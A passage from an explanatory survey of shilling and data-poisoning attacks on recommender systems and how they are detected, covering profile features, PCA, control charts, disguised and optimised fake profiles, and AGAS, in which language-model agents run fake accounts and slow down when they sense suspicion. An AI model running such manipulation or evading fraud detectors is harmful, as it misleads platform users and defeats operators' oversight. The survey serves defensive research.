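The denominator is the same for every profile, so only the numerator, the gap between a profile's number of ratings and the average, affects how profiles rank. In the smaller MovieLens table, where the average user rated 106 films, an account that rated all 1,682 would be 1,576 ratings from the average. An account that rated 50 would be only 56 from it, no further than many genuine users.

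### Testing a profile against a known attack

Williams found that these general features could not reliably separate fakes from eccentric but honest people, especially when the fake profiles were short, so he added features that measure how well a profile fits a particular attack.

For the average attack, the detector has to guess which item is the target. It takes each item to which the profile gave the highest rating, sets it aside as the suspected target, and calculates how closely the remaining ratings follow the items' averages. It then keeps the guess that gives the closest fit:

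$$\mathrm{MeanVar}_u = \min_{t}\; \frac{1}{n_u - 1}\sum_{i \in P_u,\, i \neq t}(r_{u,i} - \bar{r}_i)^2$$

Here is an invented example with five films:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the site | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Average-attack profile | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Genuine profile | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The fake has only one 5, so film E is the suspected target. The other four ratings differ from the averages by 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the mean of the squares, which is the profile's score, is about 0.06. A low score means that the profile's ratings are close to the average for every film except the suspected target. The genuine profile has two possible targets. Setting aside film E gives 1.96 and setting aside film A gives 3.40, so its score is the lower value, 1.96. Real attackers would add some random variation, which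 would make the gap between the two profiles' scores smaller.

Random-attack profiles need the reverse test, because their filler ratings don't depend on the films' individual averages. The detector again tries each possible target, but looks for the lowest correlation between the remaining ratings and the averages.

For segment attacks, Williams used the filler mean target difference (FMTD). It splits the items in a profile into those with the profile's highest rating and the rest, then takes the difference between the two groups' average ratings. A segment-attack profile on a five-point scale has only 5s and 1s, so the difference is 4, the largest possible. A genuine user whose highest rating is 5 and whose other ratings average 3.2 would have a difference of 1.8.

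Target model focus (TMF) combines the suspected targets from all profiles. The detector counts how often each item is a suspected target and divides by the total count for all items. If one film accounts for 40 of 1,000 suspicions, its score is 0.04, and every profile that has it as a suspected target gets at least that score. Although one profile may fit the average attack by chance, chance probably doesn't explain 40 that fit it and share a suspected target.

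### How much each feature reveals

Williams compared the features by information gain, which measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. The attacks added about one fake profile for every 20 genuine ones. By the standard formula, the uncertainty before looking at any feature is then about 0.276 bits, so a feature that separated the two groups perfectly would score 0.276. These are some of his results for push attacks:

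| Feature | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length variance | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 |
| WDMA | 0.248 | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.229 |
| RDMA | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| TMF | 0.194 | 0.185 | 0.174 | 0.176 |
| DegSim, 450 neighbours | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| FMTD | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.131 | 0.276 |
| MeanVar | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.222 |

FMTD identified segment attacks perfectly to three decimal places. MeanVar was designed to detect the average attack but ranked twelfth of 13 features against that attack.

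Length variance scored highest against three of the four attacks, but largely because most of the fake profiles Williams tested were long. He averaged the results over eight filler sizes from 3 to 100 per cent of the catalogue, and six of the eight were 10 per cent or more. Fake accounts of those six sizes rated at least 168 films each, and some rated all 1,682. An attacker who kept to 50 films, which Williams's experiments had shown to be enough, would be hard to detect with this feature. Most of the other features also became less informative as profiles got shorter.

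### Classifiers trained on the features

Chirita and colleagues' detector calculated the probability that each profile was fake, without learning from labelled examples. Burke, Williams and others at DePaul then trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how to combine features into a decision. In the most detailed test, Williams split the MovieLens ratings in half. He added 19 simulated attacks of various types and filler sizes to one half, labelled every profile as genuine or fake, and trained a classifier on 15 features. He then inserted new attacks into the other half and tested the classifier on it. The segment attacks in the training data targeted Harrison Ford fans, while those in the test data targeted horror fans, so the classifier could not succeed just by memorising film titles.

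Three measures describe the results. Recall, which Williams calls sensitivity, is the share of fake profiles that the detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine profiles that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged profiles that really are fake. The table shows how recall varied:

| Attack | 1% attack, few filler items | Effect of a larger attack at 3% filler size |
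|---|---|---|
| Random push | Easy to detect | Recall slowly falls |
| Bandwagon push | Easy to detect | Recall slowly falls |
| Average push | Harder, but easy with longer profiles | Recall slowly falls |
| Segment push | Harder | Very poor at 0.5%, then improves |
| Random nuke | Harder than the push version | Recall falls slightly |
| Average nuke | Harder than the push version | Fairly stable, slightly lower for small attacks |
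| Love/hate nuke | Harder | Very poor for small attacks, then improves |

Williams's chart shows that the classifier caught at least 70 per cent of the fake profiles in 1 per cent push attacks at every filler size. It did best against random and bandwagon attacks, whose filler ratings reflect almost no knowledge of the films. Recall usually fell as these attacks grew, because the additional fakes shifted the statistics that the detector used to judge them and made their ratings look more normal.

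Segment and love/hate attacks, by contrast, were hard to detect when they were small. Their profiles closely resemble each other, which becomes easier to notice as their number grows, but an attack size of 0.5 per cent is only about five accounts. The classifier's poor results on small love/hate attacks are surprising, since FMTD alone had separated love/hate profiles perfectly in the information-gain test. A likely reason is that Williams measured information gain for one attack at a time, whereas the classifier needed one set of rules for all of them.

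Missing a small attack matters most when the attack is also effective. Williams's classifier reduced the prediction shift from average and random attacks more than the simpler 2005 detector did, except when the attacks were very large. But a very small segment attack could shift predictions as much as a 5 per cent average attack. Against such small segment attacks, the classifier did worse than the 2005 detector, and it almost eliminated the effect only when the attack reached about 3 per cent, or 28 accounts.

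Williams also trained a decision tree to identify the type of attack, and it was right for 97.38 per cent of profiles. But a program that called every profile genuine would have been right for 89.5 per cent, because fakes made up only 10.5 per cent of the training set on which he tested the tree. Most of the tree's mistakes were confusing random attacks with bandwagon attacks, which matters less because both are fakes.

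Later classifiers also had weaknesses, and *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Yang, 2015) reviews several. The DePaul group's nearest-neighbour classifier failed when fake profiles were short. A method that combined several support vector machines, a common type of classifier, had low precision when the attack was small. Another method, which treated each profile as a signal and analysed its frequencies, lost precision as profiles grew longer.

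Yang's own detector uses the relationship between the ratings a user gives and the items the user chooses to rate. Bandwagon profiles, for example, give high ratings to every popular item they include, whereas genuine users dislike some of the popular items they rate. Yang fitted a model that predicts eight features of the chosen items from 12 features of the ratings, and used this relationship to separate fake profiles from genuine ones. The detector outperformed a nearest-neighbour classifier on two MovieLens datasets.

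### Why a good detector can flag mostly genuine users

Williams's classifier wrongly flagged about 0.5 to 3 per cent of genuine profiles in the push tests. Because genuine users usually far outnumber fake ones, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose a site has 10,000 genuine users and 100 fake accounts, and its detector catches 99 per cent of the fakes. If it also flags 5 per cent of genuine users, it flags 500 of them along with the 99 fakes:

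99 ÷ (99 + 500) ≈ 17 per cent precision

Five of every six accounts it flags belong to real people. The next table keeps everything the same except the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Genuine users flagged | Fakes caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 99 | 17% |
| 3% | 300 | 99 | 25% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

Catching every fake would hardly change these figures. Precision depends mainly on how the false-positive rate compares with the number of fakes per genuine user. When the two are equal, as in the 1 per cent row, precision is about half, and a site that wants nine in ten flags to be correct can flag only about one genuine user in a thousand.

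Williams's data had even fewer fakes. When he ran the classifier with no attack present, it flagged about 3 per cent of genuine profiles. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 28 of the 943 MovieLens users, while a 1 per cent attack would add only nine fakes. Even if the classifier caught all nine, its precision would be only 9 ÷ 37, or 24 per cent.

The harm from wrongly flagging genuine users depends on what the operator does with the flags. In Williams's experiment, leaving out the flagged profiles raised the mean absolute error from 0.7742 to 0.7772, which was not a statistically significant difference. The operator can tolerate many mistakes if flagged users only stop influencing other people's recommendations, but fewer if it closes their accounts. Accuracy may also fall more for people with unusual tastes than the average shows.

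### Detection without examples of attacks

A classifier needs labelled examples, which an operator may not have. In *Lies and propaganda* (2007) and *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (2007), Mehta criticised the existing detectors for low precision and for needing a lot of training data. His unsupervised alternative looks for structure in the ratings without anyone first labelling profiles as genuine or fake.

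The best-known version uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large table. It works as follows:

1. Convert the ratings to a common scale so that 0 means average, and fill the empty cells with 0.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of users varies together across the items.
3. Find the main patterns, or components, and each user's weight on them. A weight far from 0 means that the user's ratings follow the pattern or its opposite.
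4. Square each user's weights on the first few components and add them up.
5. Rank the users by this total and flag those with the lowest.

Suppose the strongest pattern on a film site is that people who like action films tend to dislike romances, and vice versa. The ratings in the table below are invented, and each is shown as a deviation from the film's average. The last column adds the two action ratings and subtracts the two romance ratings to give a rough measure of how strongly a profile follows this pattern.

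| Profile | Action 1 | Action 2 | Romance 1 | Romance 2 | Strength of pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | +6 |
| Dan | −1 | −2 | +2 | +1 | −6 |
| Fake 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fake 2 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Ann and Dan have opposite tastes, but both are far from 0. The fakes are close to 0 because their filler ratings vary randomly around an average and don't reflect any taste. The fakes also share a target item, but one item among thousands adds little to the main patterns.

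Coordination is detectable here because the attacker needs many profiles and generates them all the same way. Any one of them might pass for a person with bland opinions, but together they form a dense group that has almost nothing in common with the patterns in everyone else's tastes. The method works whether Eve used the random or the average attack, provided that her accounts have this property. If the profiles shared many carefully chosen items, they might create a strong pattern of their own and would then no longer have the lowest totals.

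Mehta reports high accuracy for his two statistical methods. PCA remains a standard tool, and Data Skeptic's 2025 podcast episode *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* includes it among methods for finding fake accounts.

The main drawback of PCA detection is that it ranks accounts by suspicion without showing how many are fake. The operator has to guess the size of the attack to decide how many to flag. If there are 50 fakes and the operator flags 100 accounts, at least half of the flagged accounts are genuine, however good the ranking. Flagging only 25 leaves at least half of the fakes in place. If there is no attack, every flagged account is genuine, and some will probably belong to new customers, since a profile with few ratings consists mostly of zeros. Later researchers tried to remove the need for a guess, for example by running PCA both before and after adding random noise to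 the ratings.

### Starting from the item under attack

Instead of asking which accounts look fake, an operator can ask which items are receiving strange ratings. Williams borrowed a method from factories, where engineers plot measurements of a product on a control chart and investigate any that fall outside set limits. He grouped films by their number of ratings and their average rating, then calculated limits for a film's average from other films in its group:

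$$\bar{X} \pm \frac{3\,\bar{S}}{\sqrt{n - 0.5}}$$

*X̄* is the average rating of films in the group, *S̄* is the typical standard deviation of a film's ratings, and *n* is the average number of ratings per film. (The formula is an approximation for films with at least 25 ratings.)

Williams's groups allow a rough estimate of what the chart would detect. Films in the least popular, lowest-rated group had about 31 ratings each and an average of 2.61, which gives an upper limit of about 3.2 if the standard deviation is assumed to be 1.1. If an attack used 28 accounts, or 3 per cent, and each gave such a film a five, the film's average would rise to about 3.7, well above the limit. Ten fives would raise it only to 3.19, just below the limit.

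Films in the most popular, highly rated group had about 246 ratings each and an average of 3.82, so the chart's limits for them are about 3.6 and 4.0. The same 28 ratings of 5 would raise a film's average only to 3.94, which is too small a change to trigger an alarm. If the accounts rated the film 1 instead, its average would fall to about 3.5 and trigger one.

Williams's results followed this pattern. At an attack size of 3 per cent, the chart caught every push attack on three groups of films that were either less popular or poorly rated, and most nuke attacks in every group. It missed many small push attacks on highly rated films with a medium or large number of ratings. These misses are less serious because films with many genuine ratings are also the hardest to manipulate.

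Timing gives further evidence. A person can't rate 100 films in a minute, and a film that suddenly receives a run of identical ratings may be under attack. Williams divided seven months of MovieLens ratings into 72 three-day periods. He treated the first 20 periods as normal, added fake ratings at random times during the next 20, and flagged any period in which a film's average rating differed too much from its past ratings. This method generally detected small attacks better than the control charts did, but its precision was much lower. One probable reason is that a film may receive only a few ratings in three days, so its average can change a lot by chance.

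An alarm about an item also helps with the base-rate problem. Return to the site with 10,000 genuine users, 100 fakes and a detector with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Suppose a control chart identifies the right film, and only 150 genuine users have rated it. The operator can now run the detector on those 150 people and the 100 fakes:

99 ÷ (99 + 7.5) ≈ 93 per cent precision

The same detector now examines a group in which 40 per cent of the accounts are fake. The calculation assumes that genuine users who rated the film are no more likely to look suspicious than other genuine users. Williams recommends combining methods this way and points out that it also saves computing time on sites with far more users than items.

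### Finding groups of accounts

Other detectors use the connections between accounts. *Estimating user behavior toward detecting anomalous ratings in rating systems* (2016) describes a method that represents users as points in a network and uses the similarities between them to exclude some who are probably genuine. It then examines which items the remaining accounts might be targeting, to exclude more genuine users and leave the attackers. This last step resembles Williams's target focus, but it is applied after most of the genuine profiles have been excluded.

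*Catch the Black Sheep* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2015) presents Fraudulent Action Propagation, a method designed to detect fraud without depending on any particular attack strategy. It works with individual reviewing actions, such as giving a certain product five stars, instead of testing whether a profile fits a known attack pattern. Methods of this kind usually start from a few known fraudsters. They spread suspicion from accounts to their actions, and then to other accounts that took the same actions.

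In a simplified example, ten accounts have given a product five stars, and investigators know that four of them are fraudulent, so giving that product five stars gets a suspicion score of 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. One of the other six accounts has taken two more actions, which score 0.5 and 0, so the account's score is the average of the three, 0.3. The program then recalculates the action scores from the new account scores, and repeats both steps until the scores stop changing. Giving a best-seller five stars would hardly count against an account, because four fraudulent accounts among 1,000 reviewers give a score of only 0.004.

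This method could still catch Eve if she changed her filler ratings, because all her accounts must rate the target. But if the process starts from known fraudsters, it can't reach a new group of fakes that shares no actions with them. It could also reach honest customers who like the products Eve is promoting.

### The trouble with simulated attacks

Most of these results come from attacks the researchers wrote themselves. Williams trained and tested his classifier on the same family of attacks, and his features included direct tests for several of them. He also chose the settings for DegSim by testing which values best detected those attacks on the same MovieLens data. Yang tested on eight simulated attacks. Chirita and colleagues used fake profiles that rated the entire catalogue and promoted three items at once, which made them much easier to spot than the short profiles that later proved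 effective.

The genuine profiles have problems as well. Williams assumed that MovieLens contained no fakes. If it did, the classifier learned to treat them as normal, and any that it flagged counted as errors. The dataset also includes only people who had rated at least 20 films. A shop has many customers with just two or three ratings, and a detector that performs well on MovieLens has not been tested on distinguishing these customers from fakes.

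High recall in such tests therefore shows that a detector can recognise fake profiles built by a known method, but it is much weaker evidence of what the detector would catch on a working site. Stronger evidence would have to come from tests on profiles designed to look normal and on real fraudulent reviewers.

Williams defends training detectors on known attacks on the grounds that researchers designed those attacks to exploit the recommendation algorithms as efficiently as possible. An attacker who abandons them to avoid detection should need more accounts to get the same effect, and larger attacks are easier to notice in other ways, such as by their timing. This argument is reasonable if disguising a profile makes it much less effective, but if a small change to the filler ratings can hide a profile and leave it almost as effective, the detector helps the operator very little.

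## How attacks changed in response to detection

In *Detection of Obfuscated Attacks in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2006), Williams and others at DePaul had already tested how much disguising fake profiles weakens an attack. They found that disguised versions of the standard attacks could be nearly as effective as the originals and harder to detect.

### Disguising the standard profiles

The DePaul group described three ways to disguise fake profiles. Noise injection adds small random amounts to some of a profile's ratings. User shifting raises or lowers a set of ratings together, by a different amount in each profile, so that the profiles look less alike. Target shifting gives the target item the second-highest rating instead of the highest.

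The invented five-film example from the previous section shows why such small changes matter. A low MeanVar score is suspicious, and the detector searches for the target among the films with the profile's highest rating.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E (target) | MeanVar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the site | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | |
| Undisguised fake | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.06 |
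| Fake with noise | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Fake with noise and a shifted target | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.06 |
| Genuine profile | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.96 |

Noise alone makes the score six times higher, but still far from the genuine score. In the fourth row, only film B has a 5, so the detector flags the wrong film and treats the high rating of film E as ordinary disagreement.

Some disguises weaken an attack more than others. Adding noise doesn't change the target's rating, but it makes the profile agree less with genuine users, so fewer of them will have it as a neighbour. Lowering the target's rating from 5 to 4 weakens the attack more on a user-based system, because it counts each rating as a deviation from the account's own average. For an account that averages 3.6, a 5 is 1.4 points above average and a 4 is only 0.4 above.

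Attackers also disguise fake profiles by changing which films the profiles rate. In an average-over-popular attack, they choose filler items from the popular part of the catalogue, which weakens the signal that features such as RDMA detect.

In *Effective Diverse and Obfuscated Attacks on Model-Based Recommender Systems*, Cheng and Hurley (2009) argued that the user-grouping algorithms tested by Mobasher et al. seemed robust only because nobody had designed an attack for them. They designed one using fake profiles that had little in common with each other. PCA detection depends on fakes being alike, and with some further disguise, these profiles could escape it and still be effective.

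### Attacks as an optimisation problem

In all of these attacks, a person works out what a good fake profile should look like. From the mid-2010s, researchers increasingly had a program search for the profiles instead. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, set out the problem that such a program tries to solve. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\min_{F}\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta^*\big) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{rec}}\big(\theta;\, R \cup F\big)$$

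*R* is the genuine data, *F* is the fake data and *θ* stands for the recommender's parameters, such as the latent factors in matrix factorisation. The right-hand side is the operator's ordinary training, which finds the parameters that best fit all the data, including the fakes. The left-hand side is the attacker's choice of fake data. The attack loss is low when the trained recommender gives the target high scores for genuine users. The number of fake accounts and the number of items per account are both limited.

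Checking every possibility is out of the question. Sixty accounts that each choose 38 films from a catalogue of 3,232 make 2,280 choices, which gives up to about 10^8,000 combinations. Gradient-based attacks search step by step instead:

1. Train a recommender on the genuine data and a first guess at the fake data.
2. Calculate how a small change to each fake entry would alter the target's scores.
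3. Adjust the entries in the direction that helps the target most.
4. Turn the result back into valid profiles, then repeat.

The calculation needs entries that can change by tiny amounts, but an account has either bought a book or not. The last step therefore converts the result back into whole interactions. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *RecAD* that this conversion loses information, so the final profiles are not the best possible ones.

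Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) applied this approach to matrix factorisation in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the recommender, which few real attackers would have, in order to find out how much damage a highly capable one could do. One version of their attack also deals with detection. It draws fake data at random with probability

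$$p(F) \;\propto\; p_0(F)\, e^{\mu\, U(F)}$$

where *p*₀ is high for ratings that resemble those of genuine users, *U* measures how well the fake data serve the attacker, and *μ* sets the balance between the two. Suppose one set of profiles is ten times as typical of genuine users as another, but the second scores one unit higher on *U*. When *μ* is 0, the program prefers the typical set by ten to one. When *μ* is 3, the second set gains a factor of about 20 and becomes the favourite by two to one. Concealment is now a quantity that the attacker can trade for effect, rather than a disguise added afterwards.

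Other researchers used optimisation to attack newer kinds of recommender. Some systems treat users and items as points in a network, linked wherever a user has rated an item, and recommend items a few links away from the user. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports that, with 1 per cent fake users, its attack could get an item recommended to 580 times as many genuine users in certain scenarios. A ratio that large is possible only if the item was recommended to almost nobody before the attack. For example, if one user in 10,000 had it on a list, 580 times as many would be 5.8 per cent. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) attacked recommenders based on deep neural networks. Their attack still worked, and still beat earlier ones, when they added a detector that looked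 for unusual statistical patterns in the ratings.

In a second line of work, researchers trained neural networks to imitate genuine profiles. AUSH, the attack in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020), uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces fake profiles, starting from the profiles of real users, and the other learns to tell them from genuine ones. As the second network improves, the first has to produce more convincing fakes, so the attacker is in effect training against a private detector.

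### Attacking an unknown recommender

In step 1 of the gradient method, the attacker trains a recommender, but companies rarely disclose theirs. Attackers therefore optimise fake profiles against a substitute model and hope that they also work on the real one. Xie and colleagues found that the profiles are often less effective on other recommenders. RevAdv, an established gradient attack, used WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, as its substitute. It raised the targets' hit ratio in top-10 lists by 32 per cent on WRMF, but by only 16 to 22 per cent on three other recommenders.

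Their remedy, SharpAP, adds a step to the search. After training the substitute, the program changes its parameters slightly, in whichever direction weakens the attack most, and then improves the fake profiles against this altered model. Profiles that survive the change should depend less on the details of one recommender. Xie and colleagues support the idea with an upper limit on the attack loss for the real system:

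$$L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_v) \;\le\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*) \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}K\varepsilon^2$$

Here *θ*ᵥ is the real system's parameters, *θ*\* the substitute's, *ε* the greatest distance between them, and *K* a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change. SharpAP reduces the first two terms on the right.

The limit is useful only if the two sets of parameters are close together, which is doubtful. In matrix factorisation, reversing the sign of every latent factor leaves all the predictions unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel when the model multiplies a user's factors by an item's. Two systems can therefore make identical recommendations from parameters that are far apart, so the case for SharpAP depends on its experiments.

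Those experiments added 1 per cent fake users to several public datasets and gave each fake user as many interactions as the average genuine user. The table shows the share of genuine MovieLens users who had at least one of five target films in their top 20 recommendations. PGA is the gradient attack from Li's 2016 paper, BPR learns which of two items a user prefers, and LightGCN is a graph-based recommender.

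| Attack | WRMF | BPR | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14% | 2.94% | 4.17% |
| Popular and random filler items | 6.30% | 2.98% | 4.18% |
| PGA | 6.72% | 2.98% | 4.34% |
| AUSH | 7.31% | 3.15% | 4.85% |
| RevAdv | 7.43% | 3.33% | 4.91% |
| RevAdv with SharpAP | 7.83% | 4.34% | 6.42% |

SharpAP clearly improved RevAdv, especially on the two systems that differed from the substitute, but the effects were small in absolute terms. On LightGCN, 60 fake accounts got a target film recommended to about 135 more of the 6,014 users. On a larger Amazon book dataset, the strongest attack on any of the five recommenders raised the share of users shown the target item from 0.16 to 0.25 per cent. If that increase applied to all 52,643 users, 526 fake accounts with some 30,000 interactions between them would have reached about 48 more people.

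Lam and Riedl's 100 shills had put the average target on about half of all users' lists. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but one reason for the gap is probably that Lam and Riedl's accounts rated every film in the catalogue, while the fake accounts in the other experiment had 38 interactions each.

Xie and colleagues also found unpopular items harder to promote, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that sparsely rated films were the easiest targets. The difference depends partly on how promotion is measured. On WRMF, RevAdv with SharpAP raised the hit ratio of popular targets from 8.7 to 12.2 per cent and that of unpopular ones from 0.26 to 0.53 per cent, so the unpopular films gained far fewer new viewers but doubled their audience. It also depends on the type of recommender. In nearest-neighbour prediction, fake profiles can more easily be among the neighbours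 when a film has few genuine ratings. In a model with latent factors, Xie and colleagues suggest, such a film starts far from most users' tastes.

An attacker who can query the real system may be able to copy it instead of guessing how it works. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training a substitute model on the ranked lists a recommender returns. The attack then adds items to existing users' histories, which requires control of their accounts. Wang and colleagues consider such attacks easy for platforms to block, because accounts are usually tied to an email address or a phone.

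### Language-model agents in charge of the accounts

Even an optimised profile is fixed once the program has produced it. The next attacks used language models to run the accounts and change their behaviour as the attack proceeded. In one early version, each fake account had its own agent, which rewrote the account's profile until it passed a check. But the agents all followed similar instructions, which could leave a shared pattern for detectors to find.

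*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes AGAS, an attack in which a coordinating agent directs the whole group of fake accounts. In each round, the coordinator gives every account one of four roles: exploring how the recommender reacts, rating ordinary items as cover, promoting the target, or doing nothing. It tracks the target's rank in the recommendations its own accounts receive. It also watches for signs of suspicion, such as the platform ignoring more of the accounts' actions. If these signs increase, it slows the attack and rests the most exposed accounts.

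On the smaller MovieLens dataset, AGAS raised the share of users with an unpopular target film in their top ten recommendations from 0.18 to 4.0 per cent on a matrix-factorisation system. The best earlier attack reached 1.36 per cent with the same number of fake accounts. A full attack took about 24 minutes. AGAS was weaker when a small language model controlled it, but it still outperformed the other two agent-based attacks using the same model.

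Nguyen and colleagues tried five detectors. They include the DePaul group's classifier and PCA, along with two methods designed to find coordinated groups. The table gives their results on the smaller MovieLens dataset, with AgentAttack, an earlier agent-based attack, for comparison:

| Detector | AgentAttack fakes caught | AGAS fakes caught | Precision against AGAS | Accuracy against AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
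| DePaul classifier | 89% | 35% | 36% | 39% |
| PCA | 76% | 30% | 38% | 36% |
| DHAGCN (network-based) | 88% | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| GAGE (groups) | 76% | 31% | 36% | 40% |
| MD-CBA (groups) | 74% | 30% | 36% | 39% |

The last column matters more than the drop in recall, because a detector that classifies only 39 per cent of profiles correctly is worse than a coin toss. An operator could do better by reversing all its verdicts. Assuming the measures have their usual meanings, the figures imply that about half the profiles in the test were fake and that the detectors flagged a larger share of genuine users than of fakes. Unless the results contain a mistake, AGAS's fake profiles looked more normal to the detectors than real users' profiles did. A detector retrained on AGAS profiles might learn to use that difference, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report trying this.

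### Attacks on generative recommenders

Some companies now use generative recommenders, which work much like language models. The system gives each item a code made of a few tokens, represents a user's history as a sequence of these codes, and generates the code of the item likely to come next. Unlike in a table of ratings, the order of items matters, so an attacker can try to train the system to predict that one particular item follows another.

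*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) describes an attack that uses a popular item as a trigger. The attacker adds fake user histories in which the target, the item they want to promote, comes straight after the trigger. The aim is to have the system recommend the target to genuine users who have just looked at the trigger. In one example, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target an obscure metal clamp. For a user whose last item was the caliper, the attack moved the clamp from outside the system's top 50 suggestions to first place.

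AlignPoison also selects the items that come before the trigger. It queries the recommender to find items that the system often recommends and after which it already tends to recommend the trigger. The table covers only histories that end with the trigger and shows how many percentage points each of three attacks added to the share of top-ten lists containing the target. "Industrial" and "Office" are Amazon product datasets, and MicroLens is a dataset of short videos.

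| Data | Fake share of training data | Random items, then target | Random items, trigger, target | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Placing the trigger before the target accounts for much of the effect, and an attacker needs only a best-seller list to do it. On the two Amazon datasets, choosing the earlier items carefully helped more at an attack size of 0.5 per cent than at 1 per cent, and at 1 per cent it made almost no difference on Office. On MicroLens, it more than doubled the effect at both sizes.

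These increases are far larger than those in the SharpAP experiments, but they apply to a narrower group. An attack that reaches a third of the people who have just looked at one best-seller may reach only a small part of a site's customers. That may be all a seller wants, and the narrow reach makes the attack harder to notice in site-wide statistics. The system's accuracy for other users hardly changed on the Amazon data, but on MicroLens the 0.5 per cent attack reduced the share of users whose next item was in their top ten recommendations from 6 to 4 per cent.

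Zhang and colleagues tested whether Fraudulent Action Propagation, a 2015 method that spreads suspicion between accounts with shared actions, could find the fake profiles. They set it to flag 1 per cent of genuine users, and it caught between 0.0 and 1.2 per cent of the fake ones. Flagging 1 per cent of accounts at random would do about as well.

The detector failed badly, but the test was hard for it. Zhang and colleagues started it from five accounts selected for their activity, the size of their profiles and the rarity of their items, rather than from known fraudsters. AlignPoison's fake histories contain at most four items, so these accounts may well have been genuine customers, in which case the detector would have spread suspicion from the wrong people.

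A second check looked for histories that the recommender represents internally in an unusual way. It was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake history looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, where chance is 0.5. The check scored 0.88 to 0.94 on a bandwagon-style attack and 0.64 to 0.71 on AlignPoison, so AlignPoison was still somewhat detectable. The check also examined each fake history without its last item, the target, which is the only item that all fakes promoting the same product must share.

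None of these experiments looked for the attack by examining each item's records. On MicroLens, each target had one to five genuine records. A 1 per cent attack adds about 380 fake histories, or 19 per target if 20 targets share them equally. A little-known video should be easy to spot if it suddenly goes from five records or fewer to 20 or more, most of them straight after the same popular video in users' histories. The attacker could spread the records over a longer period or use several triggers, but the attack became weaker in the one test where several targets shared a trigger.

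### Are the attackers winning?

In the experiments, an attacker who designs profiles after a detector has been published can usually get past it and keep most of the attack's effect. The attacker moves last in nearly all of them, so few show what happens when the operator responds. AGAS was tested against a 2007 classifier, a 2009 PCA method and newer detectors, and AlignPoison was tested against a 2015 method. None of these studies reports retraining a detector on the new profiles. Real operators can retrain their detectors, but they first have to find some of the fake profiles.

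Defences that need no examples of the attack regained some ground. Xie and colleagues tried three of them against SharpAP: PCA detection, and two methods that train the recommender to withstand manipulation, called APT and PamaCF. One set of attacks tried to promote popular films to women but not to men. The table shows the gap between the two groups' top-ten hit ratios, in percentage points, when RevAdv used SharpAP:

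| Recommender | No attack | Attack | With PCA | With APT | With PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 1.12 | 3.62 | 2.54 | 2.79 | 2.34 |
| LightGCN | 3.51 | 6.26 | 5.91 | 5.74 | 5.22 |

Because some gap existed before the attack, it is fairer to judge each defence by how much of the increase it removed. This assumes that the defence would not have changed the gap without an attack. PamaCF removed about half of the increase on BPR and 38 per cent on LightGCN. Against SharpAP versions of two other attacks, it removed between 38 and 58 per cent. PCA, by then more than 15 years old, still removed 43 per cent on BPR. None of the defences stopped the attack, but they reduced its effect more than one would expect from the detection scores for AGAS and AlignPoison.

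The attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. SharpAP requires genuine users' interactions, which Xie and colleagues say attackers could collect from public profiles or open interfaces. Nguyen and colleagues say AGAS works without inside access, but their procedure takes the complete table of genuine ratings as an input. AlignPoison needs the least information, using only the catalogue and the recommender's answers to queries. On MicroLens, it achieved nearly its full effect with a limit of 100 queries.

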